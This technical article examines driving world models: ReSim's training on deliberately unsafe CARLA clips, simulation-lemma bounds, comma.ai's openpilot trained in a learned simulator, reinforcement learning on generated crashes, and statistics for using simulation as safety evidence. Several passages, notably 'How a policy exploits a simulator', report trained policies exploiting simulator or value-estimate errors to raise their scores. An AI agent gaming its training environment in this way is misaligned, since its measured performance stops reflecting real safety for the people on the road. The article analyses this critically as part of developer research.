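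A vehicle's turn signal should warn of a movement rather than result from it, and *Making the World React Realistically* shows a signal that comes on before the vehicle starts to move sideways.

Even if the model draws the light correctly, it may get the other traffic wrong. When a car enters a junction on red, other cars should be crossing. A model trained on lawful drivers has mostly seen cars enter when the way was clear, so it may draw the correct red light above an empty road. The policy would then run the light without meeting the cross traffic that makes doing so dangerous.

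### ReSim and deliberately bad driving

To teach a model the consequences of bad driving, developers need examples of it, which a simulator can supply without hurting anyone. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on about 4 million clips of online driving videos from OpenDV, 85,000 clips of recorded human driving from NAVSIM, and 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA.

About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving. In these, a competent program drives for one second, then another takes over for four seconds and steers off course, forces a lane change, or disables the brakes and accelerates into the car ahead. These clips make up only about 1 per cent of the total, although the team may have shown them to the model more often than that.

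ReSim builds on CogVideoX, a general video generator, and generates four seconds of video from nine past frames and a planned path. During training, the team hid the path in half of the NAVSIM clips so that the model also learned to predict ordinary driving without it. They never hid the path in the CARLA clips, because the model could then have learned that cars sometimes swerve off the road for no reason.

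The team also changed the training in two ways to keep motion coherent, especially in response to unsafe actions. They trained more often on very noisy video, because with little noise the network can recover a frame by averaging its neighbours and learns less about motion. They also added a loss term that compares the predicted change between frames with the real change, over intervals of one to four latent steps.

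| | Vista | ReSim without CARLA data | ReSim | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following a path, Waymo data (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Choosing between two policies, NAVSIM score (higher is better) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 94.2 |

For the first row, the researchers used a network to estimate the car's path from each generated video, then compared that path with the requested one. The reference is the same network's error on the real video. ReSim's error was 54 per cent lower than Vista's, although ReSim had never been trained on Waymo data. The CARLA clips account for a little under a third of that improvement. The rest must come from other differences, such as the base model and the new training methods.

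The ReSim paper claims a gain of over 50 per cent in controllability for both expert and non-expert actions, but the Waymo paths used for that figure all came from ordinary human driving. For non-expert actions, the team asked 15 people 40 questions each, comparing videos that Vista, ReSim and ReSim without CARLA data generated from the same unsafe path. ReSim received the most votes for realism and for following the path, but the votes don't measure how far the car strayed from the requested path or whether the consequences were right.

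ReSim also scored 86.6 for planning on NAVSIM, compared with 84.6 for LAW, the best earlier planner based on a world model in the comparison. In this test, ReSim receives no planned path. It predicts what a human driver would see next, and another network works out the path from the video. Inferring a green light from the habits of good drivers does no harm here, because the aim is to drive as they would. The result is therefore not evidence that ReSim predicts the consequences of bad actions.

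The policy-selection test is more relevant. It used 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video for each policy's plan. A reward network trained on CARLA's record of driving infractions then scored the videos, and the system chose the higher-scoring plan. The chosen plans had a NAVSIM score of 74.1, 25 per cent above the 59.2 achieved with Vista. Either policy alone scored less than 48, and always choosing the better plan would have given 94.2.

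Averaging the two plans scored 66.8, so choosing with Vista was worse than using no world model. But Vista used its own reward, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of its predictions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* compares Vista with an accident-trained model in a similar test, using the same reward for both. On 200 difficult scenes, the accident-trained model scored 0.783 and Vista 0.637, on a scale where perfect choices scored 0.959. The two tests are good evidence that examples of unsafe driving help a world model tell bad plans from good ones. The CARLA clips contributed 4.4 of the 14.9 points that ReSim gained over Vista.

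Neither test covers traffic lights, since the NAVSIM score does not count red-light violations. ReSim's listed manoeuvres do not include deliberately running a red light, though a car at full throttle may sometimes do so. CARLA's record does penalise such violations, but the reward network receives frames only 224 pixels wide, too small to show a distant lamp clearly. If ReSim turned the light green, there would also be no violation to detect.

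Adding reckless drivers to the data does little, in any case, to solve the problem of a hidden light. In the earlier example, drivers proceed on 98 per cent of greens and 1 per cent of reds. If 1 in 100 of them is replaced by a driver who always proceeds, the probability of green given "proceed" falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. Even if half of the drivers always proceeded, it would still be 0.66. Unsafe examples work better for an imminent crash because the van ahead is visible, and the model has to learn only that the car will hit it.

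### The same moment with different actions

Qu and colleagues also stage failures in simulation, using partly trained agents and scripted disturbances, but they add a record of what an expert program would have done at every moment. Their system, SAFER, then completed 95 per cent of its CARLA routes on average, the highest of the methods compared. It plans from a privileged overhead view, so this result does not show that it could read a lamp through a camera.

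Hard braking often comes just before a crash, so a model that learned only from association might treat braking as a cause of crashes, a confusion much like that of the light and the car. Qu and colleagues train the collision predictor so that braking harder does not raise the predicted risk. This rule is sensible for an obstacle ahead, but it excludes the real possibility that a car behind will fail to stop.

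A cleaner approach is to record several actions from the same starting point. Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) do this in *BranchDrive*, a dataset of 606 situations in CARLA. Each situation has one future in which an expert program drives normally and twelve in which the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right for 2.5 seconds, at one of three strengths. They also checked whether a classifier could predict the action from the recording just before it. If it could, a model might use the same clue instead of learning what the action does.

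A model given both the past and the action predicted the car's path with an average error of 2.2 metres, compared with 4.2 metres from the past alone and 4.9 metres from the action alone. These models predict paths and measures such as the distance to other road users, not video, but the same design would suit a test of traffic lights. If thirteen cars approach the same red light in thirteen different ways, a correct world model should show the light as red in every case.

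Investigators of a real crash want to know what would have happened on that occasion if the car had braked. To predict this, the world model must also use what the cameras recorded after the decision. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 186 cases in CARLA, such as a car pulling out of a side street. They replayed each case with the ego vehicle at a different speed, and used Vista and another model, DrivingWorld, to predict the result from the earlier frames and the new path. They scored the videos on a scale where 0 means the video matches a replay without the event and 1 means it matches the true replay. Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31.

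The earlier frames may contain no sign that a car is about to pull out, so low scores here don't prove that the models are optimistic. When the researchers moved the later recorded images into the new viewpoint and let the models fill in only the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. The same step could carry over the recorded colour of a traffic light. It assumes that nobody else reacts to the changed driving, which is reasonable for about a second. A second is long enough to preserve the light's colour but too short to show whether the other driver would have braked.

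## Whether training in a generated world makes a better driver

Even if a world model draws every light correctly and keeps cause and effect in order, it will still differ from the real world in some ways. A developer needs to know how much those differences harm a policy trained in the model. The standard answer in reinforcement-learning theory is the simulation lemma, which bounds the gap between a policy's score in the model and its score in reality.

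### The simulation lemma

Suppose a policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less, so that roughly 1 / (1 − γ) steps matter. A policy's value is the total discounted reward it can expect. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

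where V is the policy's value in reality and V̂ its value in the model. ε_R is the model's largest error in predicting the reward. ε_T is its largest error in predicting the next state, measured in the L1 norm: the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities, added up over all possible next states. The horizon 1 / (1 − γ) is squared in the second term because a wrong prediction at one step can affect every later step.

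For a policy that decides five times a second, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, or 20 seconds, and a maximum value of 100. If the model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 0.1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next state, ε_T is 0.002, because the L1 norm includes both the missing probability and the surplus. The bound is then 9.9 points. With 1 per cent of the probability misplaced, the bound is 99 points out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

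Lobel and Parr proved a tighter version,

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T / 2)),

which gives 9.0 and 50 points in the same two cases. The older proof lets the model misplace the same probability again and again. In fact, after t steps the true and simulated futures still share at least (1 − ε_T / 2)^t of their probability. Lobel and Parr also built a two-state example that reaches the new bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. A policy optimised inside the model can fall short of the best possible policy by up to twice this amount.

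These numbers are large compared with the differences that matter in driving. If the reward is 1 for every step until a crash and 0 afterwards, a policy that crashes on one drive in a thousand loses at most 0.1 points compared with one that never crashes, so a guarantee of 9 points can't distinguish them.

### Why a low average error is weak comfort

The lemma depends on the model's largest error in any state, but developers usually measure an average over recorded drives. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version with an average in it:

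|V − V̂| ≤ (2γ / (1 − γ)²) × average error,

where the error is the share of probability in the wrong place. However, the average runs over the states and actions that the policy itself reaches inside the model, and not over the recordings.

A model could be perfect except at one step in 10,000, when a pedestrian is about to leave the kerb, and always get that step wrong. All of its error would fall on the moments that decide whether the car hits someone, yet its average error would be only 0.0001 and the bound about 2 points. If the policy then learned to drive in a way that led to such moments 100 times as often, the bound would rise to 198 points, above the possible maximum of 100, while the average error on the recordings stayed the same.

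Training tends to cause this kind of shift. If simulated pedestrians always wait, a policy trained to score well will learn to pass close to them at speed, and will then spend more time in situations the model simulates incorrectly.

### How a policy exploits a simulator

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem precisely. A world model is exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but worse in the model. The paper proves that any set containing a policy and all its small variations includes such a pair, unless the policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality, or all score the same.

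The proof considers small changes to a policy. If one raises the policy's score in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change rank in opposite orders in the two worlds. If no such change exists for any policy, every ranking must be the same in both. The same argument applies to nearly optimal policies, so considering only those does not rule out opposite rankings.

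The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that training will find it. The paper also calculates how long a horizon can be before reversals larger than a given tolerance become possible. With 0.1 per cent of the probability misplaced and a tolerance of 1 point, the limit is about 33 steps, or 6.5 seconds at five decisions a second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time, which is enough to approach a red light and stop. Over 20 seconds, the guarantee excludes only reversals larger than 9 points. The proofs cover worlds with finitely many, fully visible states, so the figures are only a rough guide for driving, but they suggest that short rollouts are safer than long ones.

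Even a perfect world model would not solve the problem, because the policy could still exploit errors in whatever scores its actions. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, argue that such errors are a more serious obstacle than prediction error in many agents that search for good actions inside a model. The agent learns to estimate long-term value from the actions of one policy, then searches among very different actions. Its estimates for those actions are unreliable and often too high, so the search picks actions whose value is overestimated. Their experiments cover simulated control tasks rather than driving, but a driving policy trained on a learned reward could fail in the same way.

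### comma.ai's simulator as both road and teacher

Comma.ai gives the most complete account of a driving policy trained in a learned simulator and then deployed in customers' cars. The company sells a device that runs openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software. The driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road.

Goff and colleagues trained policies in two simulators. One, a reprojective simulator, shifts the pixels of recorded images and treats the scene as static, so a neighbouring driver never reacts when the car swerves. comma.ai first shipped a steering policy trained this way in version 0.8.15, and in 0.9.0 it shipped one that also controlled speed.

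The second simulator is the world model. It generates the next image, and an additional output, the plan head, predicts the path the car should take from there. The policy learns by copying that path. This is close to DAgger, except that a network supplies the correct action, where Ross and colleagues used a human expert.

Human driving data contains very few examples of a car half a metre off course, so an instructor trained only on that data does not learn how to bring one back. Goff and colleagues solve this with future anchoring, which also gives the world model frames from the recorded future. These frames show where the car has to end up, and the model generates images and a plan that lead there. In their demonstration, they push the simulated car half a metre to the left and then let it recover, with and without the future frames.

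In the version that comma.ai later shipped, training works as follows:

1. A recorded drive supplies two seconds of past video and one second of video from further ahead, up to seven seconds later.
2. The current policy drives through the gap at five frames a second, and the world model generates what the cameras would see.
3. The trainer disturbs the drive with steering errors, delays, and errors in the response to the accelerator and brakes.
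4. At every frame, the plan head gives the action that would bring the car back to the recorded future.
5. The policy adjusts towards those actions, and its updated version drives the next rollouts.

The policy is trained to imitate a plan, not to maximise a score, so training does little to steer it towards situations where crashes aren't penalised. But anchoring also limits what the policy can learn. Every rollout leads back to something a human driver did, so the policy never trains on the consequences of a collision.

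Anchoring creates a difficulty at traffic lights. Goff and colleagues note that generated frames match the known future, for example by turning a light green. The image then agrees with the plan to go, but the timing could still be wrong. An instructor given a future in which the car is across the junction in five seconds might start to accelerate slightly before the light changes. The policy, which is given only the present, would then learn to set off on red or to ignore the light. Whether this happens in practice would be easy to measure by comparing when the plan changes with when the generated light changes.

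### From openpilot 0.10 to 0.11

The world model reached customers in two stages. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, it supplied the plans, replacing a hand-tuned controller that had worked out how the car should return to the human path. The video still came from the reprojective simulator.

Generated frames lose detail because they pass through a tokenizer. For the same release, comma.ai tested whether this loss affects the driving policy by passing the reprojected frames through the same tokenizer and training a policy on the result. The company concluded that the loss was "negligible" and did not make the policy worse.

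This is useful evidence that losing detail does not always do harm, but it is much weaker evidence about lamps. The test degraded the whole image and judged the policy as a whole, so hours of ordinary lane-keeping could have hidden slightly worse driving at traffic lights. The tokenizer also works on images only 256 pixels wide. With a 60-degree view, a lamp 46 metres away, the stopping distance from 50 km/h, is about one pixel across before any compression, so there may have been little detail for compression to remove. However, comma.ai also uses a second camera with a narrower view, which gives the lamp more pixels.

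The tokenizer also compresses images fairly lightly. It reduces a pair of images from 196,608 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 12, while the tokenizer in the original paper reduced each image by a factor of 48.

Before comma.ai could generate the video too, it had to change how it disturbs the car during training. According to *openpilot 0.10.3*, the disturbances now start from zero and build up. This is necessary because a world model starts from real frames, which show the car where it was when they were recorded. A reprojective simulator can start with the car already out of position, because it can compute that view from the recorded one.

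*openpilot 0.11*, from early 2026, announced the first openpilot version trained on generated video as well as generated plans. comma.ai believes this version is the first robot shipped to real users that was trained entirely in a learned simulation. The world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving. It generates 12.2 frames a second on one graphics processor. Each simulated second needs five frames, so the model runs at 2.4 times real time, and a hundred processors could produce nearly 6,000 hours of practice a day.

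The new policy improved most clearly at choosing a speed. A car that drives 2 m/s slower than the recorded car leaves reprojection's 4-metre range after two seconds. The old policy therefore could not practise speeding up or slowing down for long, and it did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on motorways. The new policy chose its speed much more confidently in comma.ai's test, which starts the car at various speeds on an empty simulated motorway. The company also reports better reactions around parked cars.

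The on-road evidence from comma.ai is that users of its test version came to prefer letting the policy control speed over using conventional cruise control. This result is meaningful because they were driving their own cars and could switch modes whenever they liked. But their preference measures comfort and trust on ordinary trips. A policy that misreads one distant light in a thousand could still be popular, since the driver is there to brake.

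comma.ai also argues that a learned simulator removes the old problem of policies that cheat by using the simulator's artefacts as cues. In its view, a policy will not cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber's policy is a counterexample, since it was far smaller than the networks that simulated its game and still learned to exploit their errors. A small policy has less capacity to memorise subtle artefacts, but an error that is simple and consistent takes very little capacity to exploit. comma.ai's stronger protection is probably that its policy imitates a plan.

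### Reinforcement learning on generated danger

A policy that learns by trial and error can go beyond what human drivers did, and it can learn from crashes. Several driving projects reported gains from this approach in 2026, though they tested those gains in quite different ways.

*CausalDrive* (2026) presents a world model in which other traffic reacts to the car. Its developers took DiffusionDrive, an existing planner, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on "counterfactual crashes", collisions that result from the planner's own choices and appear in no recording. On NAVSIM, a separate test built from real recordings, the trained planner had fewer collisions than planners that had learned only from fixed recordings of experts. Errors in the world model therefore can't explain the entire gain. However, NAVSIM does not penalise running a red light.

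*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese phone and car maker, reports a similar comparison. After closed-loop training in the world model, an end-to-end policy collided less often, completed more scenarios and kept a longer time to collision than the baseline, a state-of-the-art end-to-end policy. The illustrated case, a parked vehicle blocking part of the lane, is awkward but not rare. Xiaomi's example scenes come from the world model. When a policy is trained and tested in the same generated world, exploiting that world's errors raises its score, so a gain measured there is weaker evidence than the same gain on recorded scenes.

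*X-World 1.6* (2026) reports road tests of a policy trained in its world model. The company's own testers noticed better driving, but the paper gives no measurements. As a public example of the method, it describes a system in which the world model stays frozen while the policy learns from rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane. Lu and colleagues found that *Pong* policies trained inside frozen models did far worse in the real game, so the frozen driving model would need checking against new recordings as the policy changes.

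The largest published reduction in crashes comes from *RAD-2* (2026), which trains a planner by reinforcement learning without generated video. Its training environment shifts top-down features of a recorded scene to match the car's new position. In scenarios selected for danger, the planner's collision rate was 0.234, compared with 0.533 for ResAD, another planner. The rate of at-fault collisions fell by about two-thirds, from 0.264 to 0.092.

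These gains come in difficult cases, as advocates of training on generated dangerous scenarios hope. They also support the view that a driving system can practice avoiding other road users without photorealistic images. But RAD-2 and ResAD differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of that practice. The collision rate of almost one in four also reflects how hard the scenarios are, or how little room for error the simulated traffic leaves.

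A planner that works from features depends on the perception network to include the pedestrian in those features. RAD-2's results therefore show that a policy can learn to avoid a person it has detected, which is different from detecting a person 14 pixels tall.

### A generator that drives

NVIDIA's researchers trained the OmniDreams world model further to output driving plans, so that it could serve as the driving policy as well as the simulator. They then compared it with Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's larger driving model, in 20-second drives through 574 reconstructed scenes that OmniDreams had not trained on. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* groups the collisions by where the car was hit.

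| Share of drives with a collision | Alpamayo 1.5 | OmniDreams policy |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rear | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| All | 6.9% | 4.2% |

The total fell by 2.7 percentage points, 2.3 of which came from rear collisions. A car that fails to see a pedestrian or a red light would mostly have frontal or side collisions. The difference in frontal collisions is 0.1 points, or less than one scene in 574.

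Rear collisions can happen because a policy brakes for no reason, so reducing them is worthwhile. They can also be an artefact of replayed traffic, because the recorded cars do not brake when the policy drives more slowly than the human driver did. A policy that keeps closer to the human driver's speed avoids these artificial collisions without being any safer.

The OmniDreams policy has about a fifth as many parameters as Alpamayo 1.5, which suggests that learning to generate driving video also helps a network learn to drive. *DriveLaW* suggests the same. Neither result comes from a policy that was trained by driving in generated scenes.

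Odyssey, a company founded by veterans of the self-driving industry, has made a similar case with a general world model. *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company drove a car on real roads in India with a policy trained on only about 20 hours of data. The same world model controlled robot arms and drones and played a video game.

At 20 mph, twenty hours of driving covers only 400 miles, so the recordings can't have included many dangerous events. Anything the policy learned about such events must have come from the general video that Odyssey-3 was trained on first. The demonstration makes it plausible that a good world model reduces the amount of driving data needed. It doesn't show how well the car drove, because Odyssey's figures leave out the distance covered, the kind of roads and how often a safety driver had to take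 over.

Odyssey-3 Pro scored 66.1 on a test of whether generated video obeys the laws of physics, the highest score on that leaderboard, but Odyssey disclosed that this was the best of eight attempts at each task. This matters for driving because a policy gets one generated future at a time and cannot know which is best, while a researcher can choose among eight videos after seeing how the real experiment ended.

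### A small policy that learned without a world model

In November 2026, KE:SAI released a driving policy with 68 million parameters, trained only to imitate human drivers, without any training in a generated world. Training took less than a day on eight GPUs, and the policy beat Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator.

The roughly 1,800 hours of data came from three public sources: about 1,650 hours from NVIDIA's Physical AI dataset, 124 from nuPlan, and 7 from the training scenes that come with AlpaSim. The AlpaSim scenes are of the same type as the test scenes, which may have helped, although they make up only 0.4 per cent of the total. Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving, about 44 times as much.

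KE:SAI's developers attribute the result to preventing shortcuts. One is the copycat problem. The other involves the navigation points that tell the policy where to go, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. A policy can reduce its training error by steering straight at these points, and it will then do so even if a point lies off the road. The developers introduced the points only in the last stage of training, and hid each of them 91 per cent of the time. All three were therefore missing from

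0.91³ ≈ 75 per cent

of the examples, in which the policy had to find its way from the images.

They also trained the planner by flow matching instead of squared error. At a fork where some drivers go left and some go right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs between the two. An uncertain traffic light turns into a mixture of red and green for the same reason, and sampling one outcome solves both problems.

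NVIDIA's generator-based policy also beat Alpamayo 1.5, but because a far smaller policy can do so by imitation alone, that win is weak evidence that the world model helped. The two teams may have used different scenes and settings, so their margins over Alpamayo are not directly comparable.

Practice in simulation may still be useful. Across six benchmarks, KE:SAI's policy performed about as well as the best published policies that were also trained by imitation without any closed-loop training, but the comparison excluded policies that had such training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, closed-loop practice improved a lane-keeping model even after further imitation had brought large gains. It therefore seems sensible for a developer to fix the shortcuts in imitation learning first, which takes few resources, and then measure what simulated practice adds to the improved policy.

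AlpaSim is also a poor test of how much small details matter. Few of its scenes have mapped traffic lights, so a policy could ignore every light with very little effect on its score.

### Generated scenes as extra training data

Developers can also add clips generated by a world model to a fixed training set, which requires no closed loop. Xiang and colleagues found that such clips improved perception networks when filtered but could harm them when unfiltered. However, the red-light results of Sudhakar and colleagues showed that better perception does not always make a better driver.

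Adding rare scenes to the training data also makes them appear more common than they are. If a child runs into the road in one simulated street out of ten, a policy trained on the mixture may learn to brake for every child on a pavement. *RedLight-VLA* gave more weight to examples of braking, and its extra false stops at green lights may be a mild version of this problem. The same test should include ordinary drives as well as rare scenes, because results on rare scenes alone would not show unnecessary braking.

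### Damaging only the lamps

The results so far measure whole systems, and a world model can help or harm a policy in many ways unrelated to small details. comma.ai's compression test comes closest to measuring how small details affect driving, but it blurred the road, cars and lamps all at once. The *Pong* study isolated a small object, the ball, and drawing it better improved the policies. DIAMOND's Atari scores also suggest that better detail helps, but they don't isolate its effect.

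A driving version of the *Pong* experiment would be straightforward to design. A developer would train three copies of the same policy in the same world model. The first would be trained on normal video, the second on video in which every traffic light more than 30 metres away has a random colour, and the third on video with scrambled patches of the same size on walls and trees. All three would then drive through reconstructed streets with correct lights. If the second copy ran more red lights than the third, the cause would be the incorrect light colours rather than a general loss of video quality. The developer could repeat the experiment with distant pedestrians erased.

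The policy trained on normal video must obey lights to begin with, because damaged lamps make no difference to a copycat.

The test also has to be large. If the normal policy ran 3 per cent of red lights and the damaged one 4 per cent, a developer would need about 5,300 approaches to red lights per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A simulator can provide that many in a few days, but they should come from many junctions, because 5,300 approaches to ten junctions would mostly measure how the policy handles those ten.

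## Whether generated rare events can stand in for road evidence

A driving policy can improve by practising in a flawed simulator, and a separate test will show whether it did. A simulator used for safety evidence has to be more accurate, because its errors carry over into the company's estimate of how often its driverless cars will cause a serious crash.

### Counting miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If a fleet has done this, we can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies

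(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The same rule applies to any repeated trial. If a car stops at 1,000 red lights in a row, it could still run up to 0.3 per cent of red lights in the long term. At that rate, a car that meets 20 red lights a day would run one about every 17 days.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A comparison based on fatal crashes would require slightly more miles, because some crashes kill more than one person and fatal crashes are therefore rarer than deaths.

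Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. The relative uncertainty of a count of x events is about 1.96 / √x, so estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Even if no one had died in those miles, the rule would give an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. The miles also cover many software versions. At an assumed 5 million miles a week, a single version would need about a year to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then.

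According to the blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, RAND claimed only that road testing alone would take too long, although people often take its result to mean that nobody can ever test a self-driving car. The post also argues that a much safer car would need fewer miles to show that it is safer, and the formula supports this. A car ten times safer than a human driver would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have only a 22 per cent chance, so it would probably fail the test despite being a clear improvement.

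Less serious events take much less driving to measure. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. A company can therefore learn quickly whether its cars cause too many ordinary injuries. But a car that rarely bumps into anything in city traffic may still fail to stop for a pedestrian on a fast, dark road, and that failure would hardly affect the total number of injuries.

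Baidu requires new software to complete 700,000 km without a dangerous situation, which puts an upper limit of about one per 145,000 miles on the rate of such situations. This test will catch a badly broken version, but it can't show that a version avoids the rarest dangers as well as a human driver does.

### Oversampling the dangerous cases

Simulation helps because nearly all road miles are uneventful. A developer can divide the risk by type of event:

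risk per mile = Σ λ_i × f_i,

where λ_i is how often events of type i occur per mile and f_i is the probability that the policy fails in one. To estimate deaths, the developer would also multiply each term by the chance that a failure kills someone. Here is an illustrative example with invented figures.

| Event | Events per million miles | Policy fails in | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
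| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 2 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Other vehicle runs a red light | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Vehicle approaches on the wrong side | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.27 |

A fleet would have to drive 500 million miles to meet 1,000 pedestrians of this kind. A simulator can generate 1,000 such encounters, enough to measure the 10 per cent failure rate to within about 2 percentage points. Multiplying the measured rate by how often such encounters happen per mile on real roads gives the failures per mile, so the oversampling does not distort the result.

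The rarest events don't necessarily deserve the most simulation. For a fixed number of runs, the total is most precise when each type gets a share proportional to

λ_i × √(f_i × (1 − f_i)).

In the example, about 53 per cent of the runs would simulate the pedestrian, 44 per cent the vehicle running a red light, and less than 4 per cent the wrong-way vehicle. A developer has to guess the failure rates first and adjust the shares as results come in. The shares would change if the total were a count of deaths, because head-on collisions are more often fatal.

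The same method works within a single type of event. Suppose that half of these pedestrians are partly hidden, and that the policy fails in 18 per cent of those cases but in only 2 per cent of the others, which averages to 10 per cent. An engineer interested in the hard cases might make 90 per cent of the generated pedestrians partly hidden, and the policy would then fail in 16.4 per cent of the scenes. To correct for this, the engineer gives each scene the weight

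(share of such scenes on real roads) / (share among the generated scenes).

Each partly hidden pedestrian gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each fully visible one gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted average is again 10 per cent.

### A pedestrian drawn too clearly

Reweighting corrects how often the simulator shows each situation, but not how the situation looks. Suppose the generator gives every pedestrian slightly sharper edges and more contrast than a real camera would record at that distance. The policy might then fail in 2 per cent of generated encounters but 10 per cent of real ones. If there are two such encounters per million miles, the estimated risk is 0.04 failures per million miles, five times lower than the true figure of 0.20.

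Running more simulations makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. After 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent interval around the estimate is roughly 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. After 100,000 runs, it is 1.9 to 2.1 per cent. Neither interval contains the true rate of 10 per cent. An estimate from only 14 real encounters would typically be off by about 8 percentage points, the same error as the simulations give however many are run.

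The simulation lemma limits how large such an error can be, but far too loosely to help with failure rates of this size.

A generator can also produce the same fivefold error even if it draws every pedestrian well. Strong guidance can make it favour fully visible pedestrians over partly hidden ones, by 243 to 1 in the earlier example. With the failure rates above, the policy would then fail in 2.1 per cent of the generated scenes instead of 10 per cent.

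Weighting the scenes can in principle correct this second error, because the underrepresented cases still appear occasionally. But only about 4 scenes in 1,000 would contain a partly hidden pedestrian, and each would have to count 122 times, so the corrected estimate would depend almost entirely on those four scenes. The engineer would also need to notice that visibility mattered and label it in every scene. Requesting partly hidden pedestrians explicitly would be simpler.

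The bias can also go the other way. If the generator blurs a distant pedestrian into the background, a policy will fail more often in simulation than on the road. A company would probably notice this sooner, since its engineers investigate failures more closely than passes.

### Where the frequencies come from

A world model cannot supply the frequencies λ_i. How often it generates an event reflects its training data, which developers often rebalance, as Wayve did for GAIA-2, so that rate is not an estimate of how often the event happens on the road.

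The frequencies have to come from fleet recordings, crash databases or insurance claims, where rare events are again hard to measure. If a fleet has encountered three wrong-way drivers in 200 million miles, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per 200 million miles, a factor of 14. That uncertainty carries over to the final estimate even if the simulator is perfect.

Frequencies also depend on how the car drives. A car that leaves a large gap on a motorway will have more vehicles cut in front of it than one that follows closely, so frequencies measured with human drivers may be wrong for a robotaxi.

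The sum leaves out any event that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, gives a rough idea of how much is missing. It estimates the share of future events that will be of a new type as the share of recorded events whose type has occurred only once. If engineers logged 1,000 surprising events and 40 of them resembled nothing else in the log, about 4 per cent of future surprises would be of a new type. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types, and it does not measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

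### Testing the simulator against reality

The only way to find a bias like that of the overly clear pedestrian is to run the same encounters in reality and in the simulator. A tester can stage them on a track with a dummy, which avoids driving hundreds of millions of miles. If the simulated failure rate is 2 per cent and the real rate is the same, four or more failures in 50 track trials would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. If the real rate is 10 per cent, they would occur about 75 per cent of the time. Fifty trials would therefore probably expose an error of that size, though only for that kind of pedestrian in those conditions.

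Paired trials can also correct the estimate from simulation. The developer runs a very large number of simulations and adjusts their average result by the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs. How many real trials this saves depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose the policy fails in 10 per cent of real encounters. If simulation and reality disagree in only 1 per cent of pairs, with errors in both directions, the developer needs about a ninth as many real trials for the same precision. With the overly clear pedestrian, they disagree in at least 8 per cent of pairs, so the developer saves at most about a fifth of the real trials.

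As a rough rule, a simulator reduces the number of real trials needed only if it is wrong less often than the policy fails. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 encounters, the simulator must be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000, which is a demanding standard. Dangerous types of event are therefore worth testing separately, because the policy fails more often in them and a less accurate simulator can still be useful.

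Few published studies make this comparison for generative world models. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* comes close, because it used 100 dashcam crashes and so the real outcomes were known. Vista generated a collision in only 9 per cent of them, so a crash rate estimated from its scenes would be too low by a factor of about 11. The accident-trained model generated a collision in 86 per cent, which would make the estimate too low by a factor of only 1.2.

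But both models also generated false crashes in harmless dashcam clips. If one clip in 1,000 really ended in a crash, these false-crash rates of 2 and 8 per cent would make the estimated crash rates about 20 and 80 times too high. The false-crash rates are very uncertain because they come from 50 clips. Still, they show that a simulator can understate risk in dangerous scenes and overstate it in ordinary ones. A single overall agreement score could hide both errors.

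*WorldLens*, a December 2025 benchmark of driving world models, judges the generated video, measures how well perception networks work on the generated scenes, and has a planner drive inside them in closed loop. No model did best on everything. Models with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics, while the way things behaved was less faithful in those with stable geometry.

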